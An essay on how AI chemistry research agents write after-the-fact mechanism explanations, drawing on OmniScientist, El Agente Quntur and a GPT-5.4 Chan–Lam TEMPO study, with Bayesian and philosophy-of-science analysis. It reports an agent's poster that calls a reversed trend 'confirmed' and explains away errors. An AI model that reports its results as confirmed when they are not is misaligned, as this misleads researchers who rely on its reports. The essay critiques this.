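# Chemical explanations that AI research agents write after the fact: telling explanation from evidence in automated reports

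## How an agent's report comes to explain a number it did not derive

A research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as simulation codes, databases and laboratory robots, to carry out a research task. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) describes two early examples from chemistry. Coscientist wrote its own code for a liquid-handling robot and found good conditions for a palladium-catalysed coupling reaction. ChemCrow gave GPT-4 eighteen tools for tasks like planning a synthesis or looking up a compound. The review judged that both could repeat known procedures but lacked an understanding of mechanisms. It also found, in September 2025, that few people had tried to automate the writing of a whole scientific report. Within a year, the system described in *OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) had drafted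 a complete manuscript in each of 36 runs.

Such reports contain both numbers and reasons for them. A statement of why a chemical result occurred, such as "steric crowding raises the barrier", is a mechanism claim. Chemists make mechanism claims in nearly every paper they publish, and readers expect them. Sometimes the writer composes the claim after seeing the result and runs no test that could have counted against it. Such a claim is a post-hoc rationale. It may well be correct, but it appears in the same paragraph and the same tone as a figure that a simulation produced, with no sign that only the figure came from the simulation.

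### From the tool's output to the finished paragraph

In an invented example, a chemist asks an agent which of two catalysts, A or B, gives the faster reaction, and why. The catalysts are metal complexes that differ only in one group on the ligand (the organic molecule that binds the metal), close to where the reaction happens. In A the group is tert-butyl, a bulky cluster of carbon atoms, and in B it is trifluoromethyl, which is smaller and pulls electrons towards itself. The agent needs each catalyst's reaction barrier, the energy the reaction must overcome, in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). A lower barrier means a faster reaction. Chemists usually calculate barriers with density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate quantum-mechanical method for computing the energies of molecules and materials.

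*El Agente Quntur* (Pérez-Sánchez, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a real agent that does this kind of work with 58 cooperating sub-agents. The top one turns the user's question into a plan. Others build three-dimensional structures, write input files for the simulation package ORCA, submit the jobs and read results such as energies, optimised geometries and orbital populations. A person or program then has to work out what these results mean chemically. In the invented case, the agent subtracts the energy of the starting materials from the energy of the transition state (the highest point on the reaction path) and gets 18.2 kcal/mol for A and 16.8 for B. The output file contains no explanation for the difference.

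The two numbers now enter the model's context, the text it works from when it produces its next output. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a program around the model, called the scaffold, formats the prompt, routes each tool call, appends the result to the conversation history and repeats these steps until a stopping condition is met. The full record of the run, including reasoning text, tool calls and tool outputs, is called the trace. When the model starts writing, its context contains "18.2" and "16.8" along with the words "tert-butyl" and "trifluoromethyl". The chemical literature often discusses how bulky tert-butyl groups are and how strongly trifluoromethyl groups withdraw electrons, so a model trained on it could write a decent paragraph about either effect without seeing either barrier.

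Some agents also search the literature at this point. Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues asked their agent to characterise the excited states of DMABN, a molecule that fluoresces in two ways, and the agent noticed that its calculations disagreed with a known result. After searching the literature, it explained that its calculations treated the molecule as a gas, while the known behaviour occurs in solution. The researchers judge that explanation correct, but in their account it came from the search. Repeating the calculation in solvent would have provided separate evidence that the search could not.

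Li and colleagues publish the prompts and templates for OmniScientist, which makes it unusually easy to follow how the system gets from experiment to report. It is a general system, and only one of its 36 cases is molecular chemistry (with 30 compounds from the PubChem database), so it is a poor guide to how chemistry agents behave on average. The prompt for the experiment stage lists the analyses a full study should contain, including an instruction to "dig into WHY the effect arises, not just that it does". The write-up stage has a template for each field. The templates for biology, physics and earth science keep Results and Discussion apart, but the chemistry template merges them, as many chemistry journals do, so the passage that reports a barrier is also the natural place to interpret it. The model drafts one section at a time from a paragraph-by-paragraph outline and a word budget,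 and for each section it receives only the part of the experiment record that belongs there.

The system then checks the draft, and over the 36 runs its checks rejected 115 attempts to finish a stage. Before any experiment, the agent must state a hypothesis and say what would falsify it. It must also fill in a "claim scope" field, which separates what the data show from any mechanistic or causal interpretation. After drafting, code matches every number in the text against the experiment record, and another routine deletes any overreaching statement that the planning step listed.

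The invented sentence "B is faster by 1.4 kcal/mol because its trifluoromethyl group withdraws electron density from the metal" can pass those checks. The code finds 1.4 in the record, but the words after "because" contain no number for it to match. The system deletes the claim only if the planning step happened to list it as forbidden, so nothing at this step forces the reason to depend on the data. The instruction to investigate the mechanism doesn't ensure that either. On the published wording, the corresponding check requires at least four analyses from a menu of six kinds, each with a saved figure, so a run could pass without the mechanism analysis. A run that included one would pass whether or not a rival mechanism predicted the same figure.

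When an analysis is statistically non-significant and is not the paper's lead result, the system keeps it in the trace but leaves it out of the manuscript. It left out 67 of the 332 analyses in the 36 runs. Li and colleagues sensibly want to prevent weak results from being presented as findings, and they make the agent count the dropped analyses when it corrects for multiple testing. But the same rule would also remove a mechanism analysis that found nothing, and only a reader with the trace would know that the agent had run it.

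OmniScientist probably has more checks than most research agents. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) concludes that existing checks rarely establish whether an experiment could have falsified its hypothesis. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026), a position paper on agents in the empirical sciences, states that a fluent explanation does not verify a scientific claim.

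### What 1.4 kcal/mol can and cannot support

The number itself supports quite a lot. In the standard theory of reaction rates, the rate falls exponentially as the free-energy barrier rises, on a scale set by the gas constant times the temperature, which is 0.593 kcal/mol at 298 K (room temperature). A computed energy needs thermal corrections, for vibration and entropy, before it becomes a free energy. If the corrections are equal for A and B they cancel, and the ratio of the two rates is

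rate(B) / rate(A) = exp((18.2 − 16.8) / 0.593) = exp(1.4 / 0.593) ≈ 10.6

So B should run about ten times faster. This ratio depends exponentially on the energy difference, so it is sensitive to small errors. If the true difference were 0.4 kcal/mol, the ratio would be about 2, and at 2.4 it would be about 57. Even so, the claim "B is faster, by roughly a factor of ten" comes from a known calculation that a doubtful reader can repeat.

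The reason for the agent's result is unclear because two explanations fit it. The steric explanation is that the tert-butyl group in A crowds the transition state and raises its energy. The electronic explanation is that the trifluoromethyl group in B makes the metal more electron-deficient, which lowers the energy of the transition state. Swapping one group for the other changed both bulk and electron demand, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

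Bayes' rule in its odds form says how far a result should move someone between two hypotheses:

P(electronic | result) / P(steric | result) = [P(electronic) / P(steric)] × [P(result | electronic) / P(result | steric)]

The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result was under each hypothesis. Suppose a chemist starts at even odds and thinks the result "B is faster" had an 88% chance if the electronic explanation is right and an 80% chance if the steric one is. The likelihood ratio is then 1.1, and the chemist's belief in the electronic explanation rises from 50% to 52%. That is about all the evidence the two barriers provide about why B is faster. Reporting the rate ratio to three figures adds no evidence about the cause, because it only specifies the size of the effect more precisely.

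To do better, the agent needs a discriminating test, a calculation or experiment for which rival mechanisms predict different outcomes. It could move both groups to the far end of the ligand, where they can no longer touch the reacting molecule but still push or pull on the metal's electrons, and compute the two barriers again. Most of the gap between A and B should remain if the electronic explanation is right, and most of it should disappear if the steric one is. Suppose the chemist thinks the gap has a 90% chance of remaining under the electronic explanation and a 10% chance under the steric one. If the gap remains, the likelihood ratio is 9, which raises the chemist's belief in the electronic explanation from 50% to 90%. A mechanism claim is a tested mechanism if it has passed at least one such test that the report cites, and otherwise it is an untested explanation, however well it fits.

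These percentages assume that exactly one of the two explanations is true. But bulk and electron demand may both contribute (chemists have methods for splitting a barrier into contributions from named causes), or the cause may be something neither explanation mentions, such as a change in the ligand's shape. If the gap shrank by half, that would suggest one of these possibilities.

Another, easier test of any explanation in a report is to ask whether the model would have explained the opposite result just as fluently. If the program had returned 16.8 for A and 18.2 for B, instead of the reverse, the model could have written that the tert-butyl group donates electron density, which stabilizes the metal in the transition state, and that weak attractive forces between the bulky group and the reacting molecule help hold the transition state together. Chemists have proposed both kinds of effect,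 so readers would find this explanation plausible too.

If a model would write a persuasive electronic explanation with about the same probability whether or not electronic effects are responsible for the reported number, the explanation's presence tells the reader very little. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the explanation should leave the reader's odds almost unchanged. The explanation may still be true, but its support must come from something other than the ease with which the model produced it.

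### True of the chemistry, or true of the model

People who ask whether an agent's explanation is "right" often confuse the reversal question, which is about the model's behaviour, with the far-end-of-the-ligand test, which is about molecules.

An explanation can be true of the chemistry without being true of how the agent reached its answer. Suppose the invented report says that the agent recommended catalyst B because electron-poor ligands stabilise the transition state, but the trace shows that it computed two barriers and picked the lower one. The ligands might indeed lower B's barrier, but the report is wrong about why the agent recommended B, since it would have recommended A if A's number had been lower. An agent might also choose B before running anything, based only on a rule about electron-poor ligands, and report this accurately, yet the rule might fail for this particular metal.

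The second property, faithfulness, is the degree to which a model's stated reasons match what produced its answer. Checking the chemistry requires simulations or laboratory experiments on the molecules, but checking faithfulness requires a test on the model itself. Researchers have measured it roughly by changing one item in the model's input, for instance, and seeing whether the answer changes. Reading the trace helps only to a limited extent, because the reasoning text in it is also output from the model. Ríos-García and colleagues contrast language models with DENDRAL, a program from 1965 that worked out molecular structures from mass spectra. DENDRAL generated candidate structures by explicit rules and eliminated those that failed to match the spectrum, and a chemist could inspect every step. With a language model, they write, the process behind a conclusion is largely closed to scrutiny.

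Whether a mechanism has been tested and whether the report accurately describes the agent's reasoning are separate questions. A mechanism can be well tested even if the model proposed it for bad reasons, and a completely accurate account of the agent's reasoning may still describe a guess.

### Why a satisfying explanation feels like a probable one

Readers can reasonably be swayed by a good explanation, and the philosopher of science Peter Lipton spent much of his career on why. His encyclopedia article *Inference to the Best Explanation* (2000) discusses the idea that scientists infer whichever hypothesis would best explain their evidence. Lipton asks whether "best" means the likeliest explanation, which is the one most probably correct, or the loveliest, which is the one that would give the most understanding if it were correct. The likeliest explanation may not be the loveliest. For example,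 the claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is almost certainly true but explains almost nothing.

Lipton thinks scientists use an explanation's loveliness, meaning how much understanding it would give, as a guide to its likeliness. The features he says make an explanation lovely include scope, precision, unification, simplicity and, notably for chemistry, information about an underlying mechanism. These features tend to go with well-supported hypotheses. But he admits that nobody has shown why the loveliest explanation should also be the likeliest, and asks, "Why should we suppose that ours is the loveliest of all possible worlds?" He adds that the worry may be overdone, since David Hume's sceptical argument makes the success of any method of induction equally mysterious.

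For human chemists, then, the loveliness of an explanation is a usable guide to whether it is true, though why it works remains unexplained. The guide looks weaker when a language model writes the explanation. The model has learned from a literature that chemists wrote and selected, partly for how well its explanations satisfied them, and it can easily produce explanations that read just as well. A human author who offers a neat mechanism has often tried it on other reactions, or at least argued about it with colleagues who know of counterexamples. Those habits are part of the reason lovely explanations tend to be true, and a model filling in a Results and Discussion section may have done none of this.

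Lipton defines inference to the best explanation more strictly than its name suggests, as inference to the best of the available competing explanations, when the best one is good enough. A model that writes a single reason in a single pass has offered no competing explanations, so it has not selected the best of several. A template that expects an interpretation also leaves little room to answer that no candidate is good enough yet, though Lipton notes that scientists sometimes decline to infer any of them.

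He also observes that when people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened rather than something else. A good answer cites a cause that made the difference. Rising temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer went up rather than down, but not why it went up rather than breaking the glass. In the invented example, "the metal activates the bond" may be true, but it applies to both A and B, so it cannot explain why B is faster. The steric and electronic explanations both remain possible, because the catalysts differ in both respects.

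Lipton's historical case shows how to narrow down possible explanations and test one. In the 1840s the physician Ignaz Semmelweis wanted to know why women in one maternity ward died of childbed fever far more often than women in another ward of the same hospital. The contrast let him rule out every cause common to both wards, such as epidemic influences. It also drew his attention to the medical students, who came straight from autopsies and examined women only in the first ward. He then had them disinfect their hands, and the fever in that ward declined. Disinfection tested his explanation, as moving the groups along the ligand does for A and B. It should not have affected the fever if the cause lay elsewhere.

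### Hypothesising after the results are known

The social psychologist Norbert Kerr gave the best-known name to fitting hypotheses to finished results. *HARKing* (1998), short for hypothesising after the results are known, defines it as presenting a hypothesis based on or informed by one's results as if one had held it all along. Kerr cited survey data suggesting that researchers widely practised at least some forms of HARKing and widely disapproved of them. He suspected that the harms outweighed the benefits, but conceded that the question was open. Philosophers have since taken up that question, including Rubin (2022), whose *The Costs of HARKing* critically examines the twelve potential harms Kerr listed.

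An agent's post-hoc rationale is not always HARKing in Kerr's sense. A report that says "the lower barrier is consistent with electron withdrawal" doesn't claim to have predicted anything. *HARKing: From Misdiagnosis to Misprescription*, by Aydin Mohseni, lists two related practices that fit better. STARKing, or storytelling after results are known, means attaching a narrative to a finding after seeing the data, to make the finding more plausible. THARKing, or transparent HARKing, means saying openly that the hypothesis came after the data. The distinction matters for agents because safeguards tend to target HARKing proper. OmniScientist requires its agent to fix a hypothesis before the experiment. These hypotheses do fail, with two of the 36 runs ending in a verdict of refuted and 17 in mixed. But this safeguard doesn't test a reason that first appears in the discussion, because that reason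 was never the hypothesis.

Mohseni also disputes the usual objection to HARKing, which is about error rates. Someone who tests 20 false hypotheses at the 5% significance level has about a 64% chance of at least one false positive, and if they report only that one, readers will think the chance was 5%. A chemistry agent can do the same thing in an afternoon by comparing a series of barriers with 20 computed properties (charges, bond lengths, measures of bulk) and basing its mechanism on whichever one tracks the barriers.

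Mohseni accepts the arithmetic but says it leaves out what a reader most wants to know, which is what share of the reported findings are false. That share depends on how many of the hypotheses were true to begin with. In symbols, with significance level α, power w (the chance of detecting a true effect) and a fraction π of true hypotheses among those tested,

false discovery rate = α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + wπ]

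With a significance level (α) of 5% and power (w) of 80%, about 6% of significant findings are false if half the hypotheses tested are true, and 36% are false if only one in ten is true. So on Mohseni's account, HARKing does harm when the hypotheses people choose after seeing the data are less plausible, on prior grounds, than those they would have chosen before, and it can make findings more reliable when they are more plausible.

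The best argument for an agent's after-the-fact explanations is that steric and electronic effects are real and common. A model that cites them is drawing on a century of chemistry, and its explanation may have better prior odds than some exotic prediction made in advance. But those odds rest largely on general rules, such as the very well established one that tert-butyl groups often crowd reactions. The claim that crowding accounts for this particular 1.4 kcal/mol is far more specific, and trifluoromethyl's electronic pull is equally well established, so the literature's confidence in the general rule only partly carries over.

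### When known facts are still evidence

An explanation may still get some support from the facts it was built to explain. Philosophers call those facts accommodated, as opposed to predicted, and have argued for well over a century about whether the difference matters. In *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus (2013) consider a scientist who already has the data and pretends to have predicted them. The natural complaint is that she claims more support for her theory than she has. They point out that this complaint only makes sense if accommodation supports a theory less than prediction does.

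A thought experiment by Patrick Maher, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, suggests that it matters whether an explanation comes before or after the result. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the jumbled sequence and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down all 100 outcomes in advance, also with heads last, and is right about the first 99. Nearly everyone trusts the second person more about the hundredth flip. Maher's explanation is that 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method, whereas anyone can recite outcomes they have already seen. An agent that explains a barrier after computing it is like the first person. It could earn some of the trust given to the second by committing to a mechanism before computing the barriers of catalysts C to K.

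Ronald Giere held that evidence cannot support a hypothesis built to fit it, because the fit was guaranteed whatever happened. Deborah Mayo replied that "whatever happened" could mean either whatever the data turned out to be or whether or not the hypothesis is true. If someone computes the average of a class's exam scores and then hypothesizes that the class average is that number, the hypothesis was bound to fit whatever the scores were, but it could hardly fit them and be false. In Mayo's terms, it has passed a severe test, one that a hypothesis is unlikely to pass if it is false.

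The invented report contains both kinds of claim. "B's computed barrier is 1.4 kcal/mol lower than A's" comes straight from the data, would have been different with different data, and is about as secure as the calculation. "Because trifluoromethyl withdraws electrons" also came after the data, but it could easily fit them and still be false, since crowding by tert-butyl would have produced the same numbers. Mayo's distinction also limits what the reversal question can show. An explanation that would have changed to suit any result is suspicious, but that alone isn't enough to reject it, because the class average would also have changed with the data.

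Bayesians also have a puzzle about known facts. Once a result is certain, its probability is 1 and conditioning on it changes nothing, so strictly speaking old evidence could never support any theory. Colin Howson proposed asking how the result would have changed the beliefs of someone who did not yet know it. The even odds in the catalyst example likewise represented the chemist's opinion before seeing either barrier.

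Marc Lange adds a case in which accommodation does almost as well as prediction. Suppose the 99 flips had alternated between tails and heads. It would hardly matter whether someone had predicted the sequence or recited it afterward, because the pattern itself shows that something ties the outcomes together. A chemical equivalent would be a series of, say, twenty catalysts whose barriers fell as electron withdrawal increased, while bulk varied at random. An electronic explanation of that series would have strong support even if the agent thought of it only after seeing the results, but two catalysts are too few to establish such a pattern.

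The phlogiston theory is a standard example from chemistry of accommodation gone wrong. It held that burning substances give off phlogiston, so they should get lighter, but some get heavier. To save the theory, its defenders proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. Lipton argues that predictions are preferable because accommodation tempts people to fudge a theory in this way, often without realizing it.

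*Prediction and the periodic table* (Scerri and Worrall, 2001), however, found that accommodating known elements, argon above all, counted for as much in chemists' acceptance of Mendeleev's scheme as its famous predictions of new ones, although textbooks often present the periodic table as a triumph of prediction.

John Worrall's general account explains how both things can be true, and it applies fairly well to the catalysts. A theory usually has a core idea and some adjustable values. The wave theory of light says that light is a wave but leaves the wavelength of sodium light open. An experimenter can read that wavelength off an interference pattern, but the pattern supports the completed theory only if there is separate evidence that light is a wave. The 1.4 kcal/mol works the same way. If other calculations have already shown that electron demand controls this family of catalysts, the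 number measures how strong the effect is for trifluoromethyl. If nothing has shown that, a report can still use the number to put a size on the electronic effect, and the sentence will look just as quantitative, but the writer has assumed that the effect exists.

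## Cases from published agent chemistry

A reader needs both the written explanation and the data behind it to sort a report's statements into computed or measured results, tested mechanisms and untested explanations. Two projects from 2026 have published a good deal of both. One is El Agente Quntur, the quantum-chemistry agent that searched the literature to explain its DMABN result. The other is a laboratory study in which OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 proposed trying a compound called TEMPO in a reaction that drug chemists use.

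### A trend that came out backwards

In a square planar complex, a metal atom sits at the centre of a square with a ligand at each corner. When an incoming molecule replaces one of the ligands, the speed depends strongly on the ligand at the opposite corner, called the trans position. Replacement is fastest with ethylene in that position, followed by carbon monoxide (CO), phosphine (PH₃) and ammonia. The trans ligand can speed up replacement by lowering the energy of the transition state (the trans effect in the strict sense) and also by raising the energy of the starting complex (the trans influence).

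Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues asked their agent to compute the barrier for replacing ammonia on a platinum complex with each of four ligands, and to compare the results with a published study. The agent looked for transition states with the nudged elastic band method, which builds a chain of intermediate structures between the start and end of a reaction and relaxes them towards the lowest-energy path. The method requires the atoms to be numbered and positioned alike in the starting and final structures. The agent couldn't produce such structures, so the researchers built them by hand.

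The table gives the barriers in kcal/mol from the paper's February 2026 version and from an updated run described in another version of the supplementary information. The reference values differ between the two runs, perhaps because the runs measure energy from different starting points, but the ligands rank in the same order in both.

| Trans ligand | February run | Reference | Updated run | Reference |
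|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethylene | 10.3 | −4.1 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| CO | 8.1 | 3.2 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| Phosphine | 7.9 | 6.4 | 17.6 | 15.1 |
| Ammonia | 0 (flat path) | 18.2 | 31.1 | 28.4 |

The February barriers are in exactly the reverse of the published order. In its summary poster, the agent nevertheless marked the trans effect as "confirmed", because different ligands gave different barriers. It described ammonia's flat path as consistent with ammonia having the weakest trans effect. It attributed the disagreement with the published values to method, because it had used a different version of DFT (the PBE0 functional) from the published study (M06). To explain the trends, it cited an orbital theory in which an interaction with a platinum orbital stabilises the transition state.

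Only the barriers in this poster are computed results, and Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues think most of the transition-state results are probably wrong. "Confirmed" means little here, since any four clearly unequal numbers would have counted as confirmation. The claim about ammonia is backwards, because a weak trans effect means a high barrier, so a barrier of zero would make ammonia's trans effect the strongest of the four. A flat path more likely means that the search failed. The orbital theory doesn't fit the results either, since ethylene should have the lowest barrier if it stabilises the transition state best, and in this run it had the highest.

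The appeal to method sounds more reasonable, because functionals do disagree. Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues reject it, arguing that different methods should still give the same trend. The four reactions break and form the same platinum–nitrogen bonds, so much of a functional's error should be common to all four barriers and cancel in a ranking. The remaining error could swap two ligands whose barriers are close, such as CO and phosphine in the February run, or the invented catalysts A and B, which are 1.4 kcal/mol apart. But ammonia's barrier is 22.3 kcal/mol above ethylene's in the reference values and 10.3 below it in the February run. The change of method would have to shift one barrier relative to the other by 32.6 kcal/mol.

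The updated run comes close to testing the agent's excuse. The agent again used PBE0, but the researchers had it refine each transition state in a separate calculation after the path search. A check of the vibrations showed that all four were genuine transition states. The barriers now followed the published order, at roughly 0.5 to 3.5 kcal/mol above the reference values. The relativistic treatment and the basis sets (the functions that describe the electrons) had also changed, so this isn't a perfectly clean comparison, but the trend was correct even though the difference in functional remained. In its plan for this run, the agent had noted that the two functionals might give slightly different results but should agree on the order.

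The updated report then explained the correct order with much the same theory, that ligands like ethylene stabilise the transition state by accepting electrons from the metal. The two runs are therefore an accidental version of the reversal question, and the agent gave a similar explanation whether ethylene's barrier was the highest or the lowest. One pair of runs with different settings is weak evidence about the agent's general habits, but in this case the explanation clearly didn't depend on the order of the barriers.

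The updated barriers give the explanation some support. The report rates ethylene as the weakest of the four ligands at donating electrons to the metal and the strongest at accepting them. If donation alone controlled the speed, ethylene should have been the slowest, but it was the fastest by a wide margin. However, the report gives these ratings in words like "strong" and "moderate", not as computed quantities. The researchers had also asked the agent how much each ligand acts through the trans effect and how much through the trans influence. The barriers alone can't be used to work this out, because a barrier is the difference in energy between the transition state and the starting complex, and it doesn't show which of the two changed. The platinum–nitrogen bond lengths in the optimised starting complexes would have helped, and the agent already had them.

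The report gets its main result right but has two smaller problems. The agent suggested that its barriers were a little high because the reference study may have used other basis sets or included a solvent. The researchers had supplied the papers for comparison, so the agent could have checked. In the printed table of free energies, the product of the CO reaction lies about 38 kcal/mol above its transition state. The product should have the same energy as the starting complex, since ammonia is replacing ammonia. The error may be in the calculation or only in the table, but the agent doesn't mention it in the discussion.

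### The same agent with rival mechanisms in hand

In another of the team's case studies, the agent computed the barrier for a methyl group joining ethylene on a nickel complex and got 13.9 kcal/mol, compared with 11.7 in a 1997 paper. It attributed the gap to three differences in method: a correction for weak attractive forces that the older study lacked, a different basis set, and a different treatment of nickel's inner electrons. Such differences can produce a gap of about 2.2 kcal/mol, so the explanation is plausible. But it is untested, because the agent changed all three at once and didn't rerun the calculation with any of them changed back.

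In the study of methyl isocyanide, the explanation is closer to a tested mechanism. This small molecule rearranges into acetonitrile when its methyl group moves from nitrogen to carbon. The agent's plan named two ways this could happen. The methyl group could move in a single step, or the molecule could first form a bent, carbene-like intermediate. The two mechanisms can be told apart because only the second requires a stable structure between methyl isocyanide and acetonitrile.

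The agent optimised several guessed structures for the intermediate, and all of them collapsed back to the starting material. A path search found one transition state and no intermediate, and the path downhill from that transition state led directly to the starting material on one side and the product on the other. Any of these calculations could have counted against the single-step mechanism, but none did. The computed activation enthalpy of 37.5 kcal/mol was close to the experimental activation energy of 38.2 kcal/mol.

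The agent did make an error in this study. It considered a route through the triplet state, in which two electrons have parallel spins, and reported energies of 112.3 and 112.1 kcal/mol for what it took to be two different species. Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues found that they were the same structure. The conclusion still holds, because a state that far above the ground state is inaccessible at ordinary temperatures. The agent probably did better here because its plan included rival mechanisms before there were any results, whereas in the platinum study it had one theory to fit to a set of numbers.

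### TEMPO and the Chan–Lam coupling

The TEMPO study concerns real Chan–Lam couplings rather than simulated reactions. Chan–Lam coupling uses copper to join a nitrogen atom to a carbon atom, forming a bond found in many medicines. The carbon starts out attached to boron in a boronic acid. The nitrogen in this study came from a primary sulfonamide, which has an NH₂ group attached to a sulfonyl group (SO₂). The sulfonyl group pulls electrons away from the nitrogen, which then reacts less readily.

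Each time copper forms the new bond, it ends up as copper(I), a reduced state, and something must oxidise it back to copper(II) before it can work again. Chemists usually use oxygen from the air for this. But oxidising conditions can also destroy the boronic acid by replacing its boron with an OH group, a side reaction called oxidative deboronation. TEMPO is a stable free radical and a mild oxidant.

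In OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026), scientists wrote prompts that GPT-5.4 used to generate and rank thousands of research proposals. Human chemists chose four from the top of the ranking. Maria, an AI system connected to the automated laboratory of the company Molecule.one, turned these into detailed instructions, ran the reactions and analysed the raw data. Chemists corrected some of the experimental details and later repeated a sample of the reactions by hand. The project took three months. Of the three other proposals, the experiments supported two and disproved one.

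*TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*, by Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues, reports the results of 10,080 reactions that Maria's laboratory ran in two campaigns. Each campaign tested all 96 pairs of 12 sulfonamides and 8 boronic acids under every set of conditions, with 53 sets in the first campaign and 52 in the second. The first campaign compared ten oxidants. With the amount of copper held fixed, adding TEMPO raised the mean estimated yield from 12.2% to 19.6% and the share of reactions with yields above 30% from 9.9% to 26.6%. It also reduced oxidative deboronation. Most of the other oxidants made no real difference or made things worse.

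The best of ten oxidants in a screen tends to look better than it is, so the second campaign is an important check. In that campaign, the best TEMPO conditions gave a mean yield of 25.2%, against 16.6% without TEMPO. Yields generally rose with the amount of TEMPO, which a lucky result would not explain. When chemists ran larger reactions by hand, TEMPO helped in 11 of 14 pairs. The automated yields are estimates that rely on computed values for how strongly each product absorbs light, but the evidence that TEMPO improves this reaction looks strong.

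### What the model expected of TEMPO

Unusually, OpenAI also published an account of the model's reasoning from before the experiment, *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal*. It is a rewritten summary rather than the raw trace, and OpenAI released it after the result was known, so hindsight may have affected the wording. It is still a useful record of the model's hypotheses about what TEMPO might do.

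The model's main hypothesis was that air reoxidises copper too slowly when there is very little copper, so a mild added oxidant should help. It rated two other oxidants, N-methylmorpholine N-oxide (NMO) and benzoquinone, as more promising than TEMPO. TEMPO was "an uncertain mechanistic probe, not an assumed promoter", to be added because its effect might show how the reaction works. The plan at the end of the middle phase left TEMPO out. TEMPO returned in the last phase, after chemists had asked the model to keep the plan's structure and refine small design choices.

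The model also wrote down in advance how it would interpret different outcomes. If TEMPO improved the reaction, that would suggest it was helping air reoxidise the copper. If TEMPO slowed the reaction and reduced side products, it was probably trapping radicals or blocking the catalyst. An earlier draft had a stricter rule comparing TEMPO with benzoquinone. If both improved the reaction, that would point to copper reoxidation as the bottleneck, but if benzoquinone improved it and TEMPO inhibited it, that would point to radicals.

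In the experiment, TEMPO helped, benzoquinone did substantial harm, and NMO made little difference. The stricter rule doesn't cover that combination of results, and the two oxidants the model had favoured did not rescue the reaction. This is some evidence against the idea that slow reoxidation of copper was the main problem, but it is not conclusive, because the chemists had changed the experiment. The model had planned to use 1 mol% copper (one copper atom per hundred sulfonamide molecules) in dimethyl sulfoxide and water, but the main comparison used 10 mol% in other solvents. OpenAI says the chemists avoided dimethyl sulfoxide because they feared the stronger oxidants would react with it.

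Later descriptions make TEMPO more prominent. Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, told R&D World that GPT-5.4 hypothesised that mild oxidants like TEMPO would help with yield and side products. The preprint's introduction calls TEMPO a promising candidate. Neither description is exactly false, since the model did hypothesise that mild oxidants as a group would help. But someone who read only the preprint would think TEMPO had been a favourite from the start, which is a small step towards what Kerr called HARKing.

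Stan Jastrzębski, who led the project on Molecule.one's side, is more candid about this in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*. He writes that the system initially doubted that TEMPO would help. With fewer experiments available, he thinks, it would probably have passed over TEMPO and missed the discovery. He also writes that the model produced plausible hypotheses about mechanism, but that "the reasoning is sometimes unclear or simplistic". If he is right, the discovery depended more on the laboratory's capacity to test unlikely ideas than on any understanding of why TEMPO works.

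### The explanation that came afterwards

After the first campaign, Rzymkowski and colleagues suggested that TEMPO helps because its aminoxyl group (the nitrogen–oxygen radical) creates a mild redox environment, which supports the coupling without speeding up the destruction of the boronic acid. They contrast this with the idea that TEMPO works simply by being a stronger oxidant. Some parts of their explanation have better evidence than others.

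The team's experiments tested the part about stronger oxidation. If the reaction only needed more oxidising power, the stronger oxidants should have helped too, but several of them increased deboronation and lowered the yield. The comparison is imperfect because the team used the stronger oxidants at half the amount used for TEMPO and ran some of them with added water. But benzoquinone was used in the same amount as TEMPO and still did badly. The data also rule out the idea that TEMPO merely makes up for a shortage of copper, since adding more copper without TEMPO helped much less.

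The role of the aminoxyl group is less clear. The team tried three relatives of TEMPO. One had a similar bulky ring but no radical, and it performed much worse, so the ring alone isn't responsible. 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, which has an added OH group, worked about as well as TEMPO, but 4-oxo-TEMPO performed much worse despite having the same aminoxyl group. An aminoxyl group alone is therefore not enough, and Rzymkowski and colleagues conclude only that the effect is sensitive to the additive's structure.

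That leaves the claim that TEMPO works by sparing the boronic acid. The side-product data seem to support it. In the second campaign, with 20 mol% copper, TEMPO cut mean oxidative deboronation from 37.3% to 30.2% while the mean yield rose from 16.7% to 25.3%. But a faster coupling would produce the same pattern. The boronic acid can either couple or decompose, and if coupling speeds up, less of it is left to decompose. Roughly, treating the two as competing reactions with rate constants k(coupling) and k(deboronation),

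product / deboronation = k(coupling) / k(deboronation)

This ratio was 16.7/37.3 ≈ 0.45 without TEMPO and 25.3/30.2 ≈ 0.84 with it, so it rose by a factor of about 1.9. TEMPO could have made coupling 1.9 times faster, made deboronation 1.9 times slower, or done some of both. The final amounts don't show which of these happened. They are also averages over 96 pairs, so the factor is only a rough guide.

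In its reasoning document, however, the model had written that if mild oxidants helped broadly and produced little phenol, the product of deboronation, this would support the other explanation, faster turnover of copper. The preprint leans instead towards protection of the boronic acid. The result fits both explanations, so it can't distinguish between them. One way to do so would be to leave out the sulfonamide, mix the boronic acid with copper and base, and measure how fast phenol forms with and without TEMPO. Phenol should form more slowly if TEMPO protects the boronic acid, and at about the same rate if TEMPO only speeds up the coupling.

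The possibility that TEMPO traps radicals also remains open. Some of the model's drafts proposed looking for molecules in which TEMPO had attached to a carbon fragment, which would be a sign of radical chemistry. The preprint's main text instead tracks the side products of deboronation and of two boronic acids coupling with each other.

The preprint is mostly careful to distinguish findings from guesses. Its title contains only measured results. Its list of contributions says the benefit "may arise" from less decomposition of the boronic acid and that confirming this will need further mechanistic studies. OpenAI's announcement likewise lists the mechanism among the things that need more work. The sentence about a mild redox environment is a little bolder but still begins with "This suggests". The February platinum poster did not make this distinction for readers.

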